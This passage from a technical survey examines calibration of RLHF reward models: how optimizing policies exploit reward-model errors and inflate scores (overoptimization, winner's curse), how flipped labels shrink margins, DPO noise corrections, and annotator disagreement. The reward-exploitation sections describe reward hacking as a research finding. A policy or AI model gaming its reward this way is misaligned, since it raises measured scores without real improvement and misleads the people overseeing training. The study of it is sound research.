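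It is unclear whether these are failures of calibration. The models learned to predict the preferences of crowdworkers. The researchers did not expect these workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. If they would also have preferred the polished wrong answer, a high probability for it was a good prediction. The researchers suggest instead that the example was unlike the training data, because a person wrote the misleading answer and the preference models had learned only from responses written by language models. Asking crowdworkers to judge the same examples would help decide between these explanations.

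### Two reward models from one dataset

Having people check a policy throughout training is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also looked for inflated scores without collecting new labels. They split the main dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. Then they optimized a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's responses with the other as training went on.

Each reward model has its own arbitrary zero. To make the scores comparable, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on a common set of several thousand responses. This aligns the zeros but doesn't correct for differences in scale. If one model's margins were 10% larger, a gap would appear even without exploitation, but it would appear from the start of training.

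The two reward models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, when the model that the policy was training against began to give higher scores than the other. The gap widened as scores rose. The team repeated the experiment for policies of all seven sizes, once with a 52-billion-parameter reward model throughout and once with a reward model the same size as the policy. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Policies trained against small ones eventually did badly when a 52-billion-parameter model scored them.

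A reward model's score for a response has three parts: the score that people's preferences would justify, an error that both reward models make, and an error that only that model makes. Training against the first model can raise all three parts of its score. Real improvements and shared errors also raise the second model's score, so the gap between the two scores measures only the errors that the first model makes alone.

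Shared errors are likely when both models learn from the same workers. Suppose workers tended to choose longer answers because those contained more information. Both reward models might learn to reward length and then overrate an answer full of padding. The gap between their scores would stay at zero while the policy got worse. The gap therefore probably understates how inflated the scores were, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated failures make the experiment inconclusive.

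### Reward scores against crowdworkers' choices

For their final models, the researchers saved snapshots of the policy during training and had crowdworkers chat with two snapshots at once, choosing one response at each turn. They used these choices to calculate an Elo rating for each snapshot. They also had each snapshot respond to held-out prompts and converted the reward scores of its responses into Elo points, at 174 points per unit of margin.

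If the sigmoid were still calibrated, the ratings predicted from reward scores would match the ratings based on crowdworkers' choices. Crowdworkers did find that the policies improved a lot during training, but Bai and colleagues report that the predicted ratings "significantly overestimate" those based on choices.

Much of the difference arose because the two tests used different conversations. On the held-out prompts, the policy wrote only the final response in a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' test, each earlier response also came from one of the two competing snapshots. When the researchers used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' actual conversations, the results were much closer to the crowdworkers' ratings.

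They also had the reward model pick a winner in each of the crowdworkers' comparisons and computed ratings from its picks. This made little further difference, which suggests that badly scaled margins were not the main problem. The evidence is weak, however, because using picks introduces its own distortion. A margin of 0.1 counts as a full win, although a calibrated model would be wrong almost half the time at that margin.

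Exploitation may not be the only cause of the remaining overestimate. If snapshot A led B by 2 and B led C by 2, the researchers expected A's real lead over C to be less than 4, because the multiplication rule described earlier can fail. A long training run, with every snapshot rated against the starting model, has many such steps. The averaging effect described above also pushes toward an overestimate. When the margin is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, the average margin converts to 174 Elo points, but the resulting win rate of 69% corresponds to only 139.

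To remedy this, the researchers collected new comparisons of responses from the optimized policies and retrained the reward models, roughly once a week for about five weeks. The final reward model's accuracy was 74% on comparisons from the original language model, 70% on responses that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% on responses from the optimized policies. In a controlled experiment, they trained one policy using 44,000 comparisons from the original model and another using an equally large mixture from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This shows that fresh data improves training, but the experiment did not measure calibration.

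### Why optimization inflates the scores

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) expresses the real average reward as the predicted average plus the average prediction error, both taken over the current policy's responses. A calibration test can show that the errors average out over the original model's responses. But optimization changes which responses are averaged, and it raises the predicted reward without regard to the error.

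Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pairs with a margin of 2, for which the sigmoid predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored response 88% of the time. In 980 pairs, that response is a sound answer, and people prefer it 89% of the time. In the other 20, it is confident padding, and people prefer it 40% of the time. The higher-scored response therefore wins about 880 of the 1,000 comparisons, matching the prediction. Now suppose padding is easier for the policy to produce than sound answers, and its share of high-scoring responses grows from 2% to 50%. At a margin of 2, the sigmoid still predicts 88%, but people prefer the policy's response only 64.5% of the time.

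Reward training often includes a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from where it started. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the optimal policy under such a penalty. The probability it gives each response is proportional to the original probability times exp(score / penalty strength). Responses whose scores are raised by errors therefore get extra weight. With a penalty strength of 1, a 3-point lead in score multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 20. Bai and colleagues used a strength of 0.001, at which a lead of just 0.01 would multiply the odds by about 22,000. A penalty that small hardly restrains the policy, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

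Random errors alone can inflate the scores of selected items, which statisticians call the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the size of this effect for a system that tests several changes to itself and keeps the one with the best result. If h is the share of the variance in measured results that reflects real differences, then a share h of the winner's expected lead over the average is real and the rest is luck.

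The same calculation applies to picking the best of 16 responses by reward score. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores 1.77 above average. If h is 0.75, its real lead is 1.32. Its predicted win rate against an average response is 85%, but the true rate is 79%.

Multiplying every score by 0.75 would correct this error. Training with log loss encourages this shrinkage, because such noise makes the model overconfident on ordinary pairs too. So a reward model that is calibrated at every score level can stay calibrated under some selection from the original model's responses. Errors on responses that the original model rarely wrote are harder to correct, because a test set contains too few such responses to affect the result.

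*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example of such an error without noise. A treatment can have any intensity from 0 to 1, and the outcome improves with intensity up to a peak, then falls to zero at 1. A fitted model that misses the fall can still be accurate and calibrated on past data, but choosing the intensity with the best predicted outcome gives 1. If the peak is at 0.9, the model predicts 95% of the best possible outcome for an intensity of 1, where the actual outcome is zero.

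*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to study how the gap grows. The gold score depended predictably on the KL divergence, and too much optimization against a smaller reward model eventually reduced it. The gap between the two models' scores was about the same for larger and smaller policies. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the policy's score from the smaller reward model but did not measurably improve its gold score.

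The amount of preference data also limits the gain from optimization. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons to train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The real gain was roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once data is the limit, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise the attainable gain by only about 12%. Optimizing further without more data may raise the predicted reward without raising the real one.

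### Calibration on newer policies

Benchmark tests of calibration, such as the one by Thies and colleagues, use a fixed set of responses, so they cannot show what happens when a policy trains against the reward model. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed the responses artificially by translating English summaries into French, Spanish and German. This raised a reward model's ECE from 14.5% to 20.0% and lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Translating only the prompts did not harm calibration.

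The model was most overconfident about responses that had been moderately garbled by random word replacement. With heavily garbled responses, its confidence dropped along with its accuracy. Optimization changes a policy's responses in a more directed way than random word replacement does, so these figures don't apply directly to optimized policies.

Several later studies adjust the reward model for changes in the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a reward model fitted to the initial policy's responses gives an inconsistent estimate for an updated policy, meaning that more data of the same kind does not remove the error. It proposes retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on responses that the new policy is likely to write, and this improved results in summarization and chatbot tasks.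 *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to unlabelled responses from the current policy, which also led to better policies.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a simulation to test Anthropic's remedy of repeated data collection. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the policy had 410 million parameters. Over four rounds, the reward models became harder to exploit, especially when each round's model was trained on all the comparisons so far instead of only the latest. The gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. These studies measured policy quality by a simulated judge's scores or by task performance, so the improvements are only indirect evidence of better calibration.

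Most direct measurements concern correctness instead of preference. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will end in the right answer. The models consistently overestimated this chance, and the error was larger when a weaker language model was writing the solution or the problems were harder. A weaker model is less likely to complete the same unfinished solution correctly, so one uncorrected estimate can't be right for both a weaker and a stronger model.

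Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tracked calibration during training, which they believe nobody had done before. Their reward is a 26-billion-parameter judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer to a maths problem is correct. They adjusted these estimates with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and kept the adjustment fixed while training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on the adjusted reward.

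The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074 over 25,600 of the policy's answers. A second judge built on the same underlying model, which took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions, had an ECE of 0.141. Neither became overconfident. The first judge's average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps. This is encouraging, but the run was short and the company that built the judge also tested it.

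When Agnihotri and Kapoor instead trained a policy only on problems that it had mostly failed before, the average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, while the true share was 0.17. The judge still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, and it accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout, so the policy was not learning to get wrong answers past it. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the overconfidence to the two calibration parameters, which they had fitted to problems of mixed difficulty, and propose refitting them on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

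## Learning from labels that are sometimes wrong

Anthropic's calibration test compared predictions with the choices that crowdworkers had recorded. Some of those choices are mistakes, because a worker misread a response or clicked the wrong button. Training with log loss fits a model's predictions to the frequency of the recorded labels, including the mistaken ones. A reward model can therefore be calibrated to its labels and still understate how strongly people prefer one response to another.

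In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for labelling mistakes when they trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors compared two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and typically answered in three to five seconds. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and the margin was the difference between the two clips' total rewards. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as when trained on the tasks' true rewards.

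The researchers modified the sigmoid by assuming a 10% chance that the contractor answered at random. They reasoned that people make errors at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better. At a margin of 5, the plain sigmoid gives the worse clip only a 0.7% chance of being chosen, but a distracted person will choose it more often than that. A random answer matches the person's preference half the time, so 10% random answers are equivalent to a flip rate of 5%.

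The error term also limits how far one surprising label can move the scores. Suppose the margin favours one clip by 5 and the label favours the other. Under plain log loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. With a 5% flip rate in the model, the slope is 0.11, because a labelling error is now the more likely explanation.

Christiano and colleagues list the error term among the changes that helped in their early experiments, but they don't report its effect separately. They tested six other changes to their method, using simulated raters that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. The difference may be due to human error, inconsistency between contractors, or the uneven pace at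 which they worked.

### How flips shrink the margins

Let p be the probability that the intended preference favours A, and e the flip rate. The recorded label favours A if the person prefers A and the label is right, or if the person prefers B and the label is wrong. The probability of this is

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

(Earlier, q stood for the model's prediction. Log loss pulls the prediction to exactly this value if the model ignores flips.) The fitted margin is therefore ln(q/(1 − q)), as Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) also derive in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. Even if everybody prefers A, q is only 1 − e, so the margin for a pair cannot exceed ln((1 − e)/e). For a flip rate of 10%, this ceiling is ln 9, or 2.20. The table shows what happens below it:

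| Intended preference p | Margin without flips | Recorded share q | Fitted margin | Part of the margin that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.660 | 0.66 | 78% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.820 | 1.52 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.892 | 2.11 | 46% |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.899 | 2.19 | 32% |

Flipped labels shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. The order of the responses survives, but the sizes of the margins also matter because a policy trained on average reward trades a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. The margin at p = 0.99 falls from 2.1 times the margin at p = 0.9 to only 1.4 times, so the policy gets too little reward for avoiding a terrible response compared with improving a mediocre one.

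A higher temperature divides every margin by the same number. Doubling it turns 90% into 75%, but unlike with label flips, the probability can still approach 100% as the margin grows. The two effects are hard to tell apart on close pairs. For example, a temperature of 1.28 and a 10% flip rate both turn 70% into 66%. But the temperature turns 99% into 97.3%, while the flips turn it into 89.2%, so only lopsided pairs can be used to tell whether people choose noisily or mislabel clear preferences.

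Flips also break the multiplication rule for odds. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and people prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each. They then prefer A to C with probability 0.988. Flipping 10% of the labels changes the recorded shares to 0.82, 0.82 and 0.89. The first two shares imply a margin of 3.03 between A and C, but the third implies 2.09, so no set of scores fits all three.

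The flip rate so far has been the same in both directions, but Qu and colleagues allow one rate for labels that should favour A and another for labels that should favour B. Suppose annotators who prefer the shorter answer mistakenly choose the longer one 20% of the time, and those who prefer the longer answer mistakenly choose the shorter one 10% of the time. If 45% of annotators prefer the longer answer, it wins 51.5% of the recorded comparisons. The flips make the less popular answer appear more popular, which equal flip rates below 50% cannot do.

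### Three treatments of the same labels

Most recent work on this problem concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by taking the log of the ratio between the probability the trained model assigns it and the probability a frozen reference model assigns it, then multiplying by a constant. The margin between two scores still goes through the sigmoid and log loss, so flipped labels affect DPO the same way they affect a reward model.

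*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares plain log loss with label smoothing and with its own correction. Label smoothing replaces a recorded label of 1 with 1 − e and a label of 0 with e. Eric Mitchell proposed it for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. The recorded labels already contain the flips, and smoothing mixes in the same share of reversed labels again instead of correcting for them. At p = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the recorded share is 0.82, and smoothing lowers it to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.756.

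A correction has to go the other way. One option is to keep the flips in the likelihood, as Christiano and colleagues did, and set e + (1 − 2e) × sigmoid(d) equal to the recorded share. Solving for the sigmoid gives (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. Chowdhury and colleagues instead change the loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose a person prefers A. The label records A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e. In the average, the loss for B appears once with the factor e(1 − e) and once with −e(1 − e), so it cancels. The loss for A has the factor (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e and cancels the denominator. The expected loss is therefore the ordinary loss on the intended label, A.

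| Treatment at p = 0.9, e = 0.1 | Sigmoid of the margin | Margin | What the probability matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log loss | 0.82 | 1.52 | The recorded label |
| Label smoothing at 10% | 0.756 | 1.13 | Neither |
| Correction at 10% | 0.90 | 2.20 | The intended preference |

A model trained with plain log loss tends to score better on an ordinary calibration test than one corrected for label flips, because the held-out labels contain flips too. If the corrected model correctly predicts a preference probability of 0.90 but the observed share is 0.82, the model looks overconfident. Testing it on recorded labels requires first converting its prediction to e + (1 − 2e) × 0.90, where e is the flip rate.

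Smoothing keeps margins finite when a pair has only one label. At e = 0.1, it stops pushing the margin up at 2.20. Plain log loss never stops, but its push weakens as the margin grows. The corrected loss is exact only on average over many labels. On a single label, its push never falls below e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.125 at e = 0.1, so a flexible model can raise the margin without limit even when the label is wrong.

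Learning from noisy labels also requires more comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues derive an error bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the probability that a label is flipped, so the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee grows with the square of that factor. A 10% flip rate requires about 1.6 times as many comparisons as clean data, and a 40% rate requires 25 times as many.

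They tested the methods by training GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers reversed 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.88 for plain DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for the corrected version, matching DPO trained on clean labels. At this flip rate, a unanimous preference gives a margin of only 0.41 under plain log loss, and smoothing at 40% would reduce it to 0.08.

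When the researchers trained a separate reward model and then a policy, the policy scored 0.78 with plain log loss, 0.87 with smoothing, and 0.94 with the correction. Policy quality therefore doesn't depend on the size of the margins alone. These scores measure the sentiment of the finished reviews, so they aren't direct evidence of calibration.

### Guessing the flip rate

The theory assumes that the flip rate is known. If the true rate is e but the correction uses a guess g, the estimated preference is (q − g)/(1 − 2g). For the example above, where q is 0.82 and the true rate is 10%, the results are:

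| Assumed flip rate | Estimated preference | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 1.78 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 15% | 0.96 | 3.11 |
| 18% | 1.00 | Infinite |

Overestimating the rate of labeling errors is worse than underestimating it. Once the assumed rate reaches the share of contrary labels, the correction treats them all as errors and the margin has no finite value. The more lopsided the pair, the smaller the overestimate needed to cause this. At p = 0.99 and a true error rate of 10%, contrary labels make up 10.8% of the total, so an assumed rate of 11% is too high. If the labels are clean and the assumed rate is 10%, any true preference of 0.9 or more produces an infinite margin.

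Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared fitting methods on simulated data where they knew the true scores. With clean labels, plain log loss had the smallest relative error in the fitted parameters, at 0.162, compared with 0.311 for a model with an error term in the likelihood, as in Christiano's system, and 0.445 for the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. When labels were flipped at random, plain log loss had the largest error, averaging 0.632 over flip rates from 10% to 40%, compared with 0.406 for the corrected loss and 0.385 for the model with an error term.

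The flip rate is difficult to find because different rates can produce the same recorded share. A recorded share of 0.82 could come from a true preference of 0.82 with no flips, 0.90 with 10% flips or 1.00 with 18% flips. Thousands more labels on the same pair would make the recorded share more precise but would not show which combination is correct.

Comparisons that share items provide some information about the flip rate. In the example with A, B and C, the recorded shares of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.89 fit a single set of scores if the flip rate is 10%, but not if it is zero. This inference assumes that the sigmoid is the right curve for the intended preferences. If people's choice curve levels off below 100%, the same data could come from a process with no flipped labels. The inference also requires items that appear in several comparisons, which few chatbot responses do.

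Developers can estimate the flip rate separately by adding pairs with an obvious answer, such as a sound response and gibberish. Labelers almost always intend to choose the better response in these pairs, so the share of labels favoring the worse one is close to the flip rate. With 400 such pairs and a 10% flip rate, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. The estimate applies to harder pairs only if accidental mislabeling is equally common in both kinds of pairs, as Christiano and colleagues assumed.

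Chowdhury and colleagues instead tuned the flip rate on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tried rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so this doesn't show that 10% of the labels are wrong. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons. If every disagreement came from independent mistakes, and both groups made them equally often, each group's flip rate would be about 24.5%. But some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences of opinion, which a flip correction would wrongly remove.

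At the tuned rate, the corrected loss still produced the best policies. With Llama 2 7B as the starting model and GPT-4 as the judge, it improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

### A reliability weight for each comparison

A single flip rate corrects the labels on average without identifying which ones are wrong. Several newer methods try to judge each label by comparing it with the model's own prediction. How well this can work depends on p, the probability that the person prefers A. In 100 comparisons with p = 0.9 and a flip rate of e = 0.1, the person prefers A in 90, and 9 of those labels are flipped. The person prefers B in the other 10, and 9 of those labels are right. So 18 labels favour B, and half of them are wrong. At p = 0.99, about 92% of the labels favouring B are wrong, and at p = 0.7 about 21%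 are.

Luo and colleagues prove a general limit on detecting flipped labels. If a pair's true margin d is known and its label is equally likely to be flipped or not, the best possible test still misjudges whether the label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 10% at p = 0.9. Recovering every flip in a dataset of n comparisons requires margins of order ln n. For 20,000 comparisons, ln n is about 9.9, which corresponds to a preference probability of 99.995%. A method with one label per pair can't find all the flips if a substantial share of the preferences is less extreme.

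Knowing who gave each label helps, because one person's labels can share an error rate. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability by alternating between two steps. It computes the probability that each label is correct, given the model's current prediction and the annotator's reliability, then uses these probabilities to update both the model and the reliabilities. If the model predicts that response A is preferred to B with probability 0.9, a label favoring B has a 79% chance of being wrong when the annotator flips 30% of labels, but only a 16% chance when the annotator flips 2%. *RE-PO* is meant to handle annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise, and low-effort or adversarial answers.

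*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) gives each comparison three weights, for the label being right, the label being reversed and the pair being a tie. To set them, the method takes the margin in favour of the recorded winner, subtracts a running average and divides by a running standard deviation. A high result adds weight to the label being right, a low one to it being reversed and one near zero to a tie. The training loss uses these weights to combine the ordinary loss, the loss for the reversed label and a penalty on large margins. Cho and colleagues state that the weights are not calibrated probabilities. Because the method subtracts the average, a label with a small positive margin can count as evidence of a reversal if most labels have larger margins.

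Qu and colleagues train a small network to weight the comparisons. In the running example, labels for A would need 1.98 times the weight of labels for B to restore the margin from 1.52 to 2.20. Qu and colleagues prove that ideal weights recover the clean margins when trusted labels guide the network. Their practical method doesn't need trusted labels. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back, and rewards weights that keep the model's outputs consistent between the two versions. Consistency is a weaker guide because a model can be perfectly consistent even when all its margins are too small. They report improvements over several DPO variants on summarization and dialogue, most clearly at medium and high flip rates.

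Luo and colleagues give each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. The probability of the recorded label is w times the model's probability for that label plus (1 − w) times its probability for the opposite label. A label with a weight of 1 is treated as correct, one with a weight of 0.5 has no effect, and one with a weight of 0 is reversed. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model gives the recorded label a low enough probability.

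Like the corrected loss, this method aims at the intended preference, but it may overshoot because it can remove genuine minority preferences along with the slips. At p = 0.9, if the method reversed all 18 contrary labels in the example above, the estimated preference would be 1.00 instead of 0.90. Luo and colleagues note that reducing these weights makes the margins grow with each refit, so they rescale the margins before computing new weights. Their consistency proof covers the direction of the fitted parameters, which determines the order of the responses, but not the scale, which calibration depends on.

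It also needs a starting model that is mostly right. A model with every margin reversed and every weight w replaced by 1 − w fits the data equally well, and only the assumption that most labels are correct rules it out. If annotators repeatedly make the same mistake about some type of answer, the starting model can learn the mistake and then treat the correct labels as errors.

In simulations with random flips, the reliability weights had an average error of 0.381, slightly below the 0.385 of the error term. Their advantage was larger on clean labels, where the error was 0.178. When flips occurred only on clear-cut pairs, with true preferences of at least 97%, the method flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. *PLC-DPO* flagged 99% of the flips, but also 15% of the correct labels.

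Luo and colleagues then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, reversing up to 30% of the labels. A reward model judged the results against DPO trained on the original labels, so 50% means equally good:

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
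| Corrected loss | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO and the corrected loss both used the true rate of added flips. Smoothing made plain DPO worse and the correction made it better, which is consistent with the arithmetic. The last two methods did much better than either, and the differences between them are within the variation across training runs. Cho and colleagues had also found an advantage for *PLC-DPO* in their own tests without added flips. Its average win rate against plain DPO was 60.5% over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

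These win rates are weak evidence that either method identifies wrong labels. The reliability weights flagged only 30–31% of the added flips, along with 11–13% of the other labels, and at most half of the flagged labels were flips. *PLC-DPO* put about 11% of its total weight on reversed labels, but the share of that weight on actual flips was no higher than chance. Both methods also beat plain DPO without any added flips. This might be because the data already contained errors, or because the modified losses help for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

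## Annotators who disagree and what one margin averages over

A label that contradicts a reward model's prediction may be a slip, as the corrections for flipped labels assume, or it may reflect a real preference for the response the model scored lower. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which is more common, using individual annotators' labels for two datasets that had previously been released only with those labels merged.

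In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, choosing the better one or a tie and saying whether the difference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the difference between the two scores. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of those preferences was significant. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

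The researchers read samples of contested pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories:

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
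| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal or refusal | How to decline a request | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance or refusal | Whether to decline at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to claim inability | 4% | 4% |
| Errors | How much a response's mistakes matter | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

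The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text without going back to ask the annotators. None of the ten categories covers careless labeling, since "errors" refers to mistakes in the responses. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so someone looking for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one. Applying the same categories to pairs on which everyone agreed would have shown how often this happens.

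The number of contested pairs doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose all four annotators prefer the same response in every MultiPref pair, but each independently records the wrong one 11.6% of the time. Their labels would then differ in 1 − 0.884⁴ − 0.116⁴, or 39%, of pairs. This calculation ignores ties and preference strength, but it shows that a modest flip rate can produce a lot of disagreement.

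### Margins on contested pairs

Better evidence comes from trying to predict which pairs annotators will disagree about. If annotators were equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, no model could predict their disagreements from the text better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues first tested ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models with 8 billion parameters on 500 held-out pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained one version on majority votes and another on every individual label. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability of the higher-scored response was 0.79 with majority votes and 0.67 with individual labels. For HelpSteer2, the figures were 0.75 and 0.72. They report that the models were about as decisive on contested pairs. Scores differed somewhat more between agreed and contested pairs for a model they trained to predict HelpSteer2's merged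 helpfulness scores. Its average score gap was 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on contested ones and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered tied.

They also measured how well a small margin identifies a strongly contested pair. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so their small margins did not help identify contested pairs.

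This failure arose because the networks didn't learn from the text which pairs would divide people. The sigmoid isn't the cause, since it maps a margin of zero to an even split. An overall calibration test can miss the failure if the errors on contested and agreed pairs cancel.

Other models did better. One kind predicted an average reward and a spread for each response, and the researchers trained it on the whole distribution of annotators' answers. Its AUROC was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with about the same accuracy as the ordinary models. Another kind predicted the distribution of helpfulness scores and reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Disagreement therefore depends partly on what the responses contain, which is evidence against the idea that annotators simply make mistakes at the same rate on every comparison. But annotators may also make more mistakes on long or difficult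 responses, and a model could learn to predict those. The results support the claim that much disagreement is more than random noise, but they don't show that taste explains most of it.

### What a pooled margin hides

Suppose the disagreement is real. If 70% of people have a margin of +3 for A over B and 30% have a margin of −3, the probability that a random person chooses A is

0.7 × 0.953 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.68

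Suppose 70% of annotators each choose response A over response B with probability 95%, and the other 30% choose it with probability 5%. On average, A is chosen 68% of the time, so log loss fits a margin of 0.75, the log-odds of 0.68. It would fit the same margin if every annotator chose A with probability 68%.

The pooled margin can even have the opposite sign to the average margin:

| Population | Share choosing A | Fitted margin | Average margin |
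|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at +3, 30% at −3 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| Everyone at +0.76 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 60% at +2, 40% at −6 | 0.53 | 0.12 | −1.20 |
| Everyone at +0.12 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the third row, the minority's preference is three times as strong as the majority's, but each person still casts only one vote per comparison. The sigmoid is nearly flat at −6, so a stronger minority preference would barely change the share choosing A. At a minority margin of −20, that share would still be 0.53, while the average margin would fall to −6.8. In either case, a policy trained on the fitted scores gets a small reward for choosing A.

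### A mixture of sigmoids

With more than two responses, pooling can also produce probabilities that no set of scores can match. Suppose half the annotators have a margin of 3 for A over B and 3 for B over C, so 6 for A over C, and the other half are indifferent between all three. A then beats B with probability 0.5 × 0.953 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.73, and B beats C equally often. If each response had a single score, the two log-odds would add, and A would beat C with probability 0.88. The true value is 0.5 × 0.998 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. No larger margin in the first half could raise it above 0.75, because the indifferent half chooses A over C only half the time.

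Each person here follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and nobody mislabels anything. Even with unlimited data, divided equally among the pairs, minimizing log loss gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.80 instead of the true 0.73, 0.73 and 0.75. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models need not be a Bradley-Terry model.

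When recorded shares violate the multiplication rule for odds, the cause could be flipped labels or a mixed population of annotators. The two failures look alike, and correcting for the wrong one would distort the margins.

### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain what the scores mean when they can't match the probabilities. Their explanation covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or a passing mood.

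They prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, here the average probability that a response beats another one. The name comes from an equivalent voting rule for ranking candidates. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs and scores that can vary freely, apart from a small penalty on large ones.

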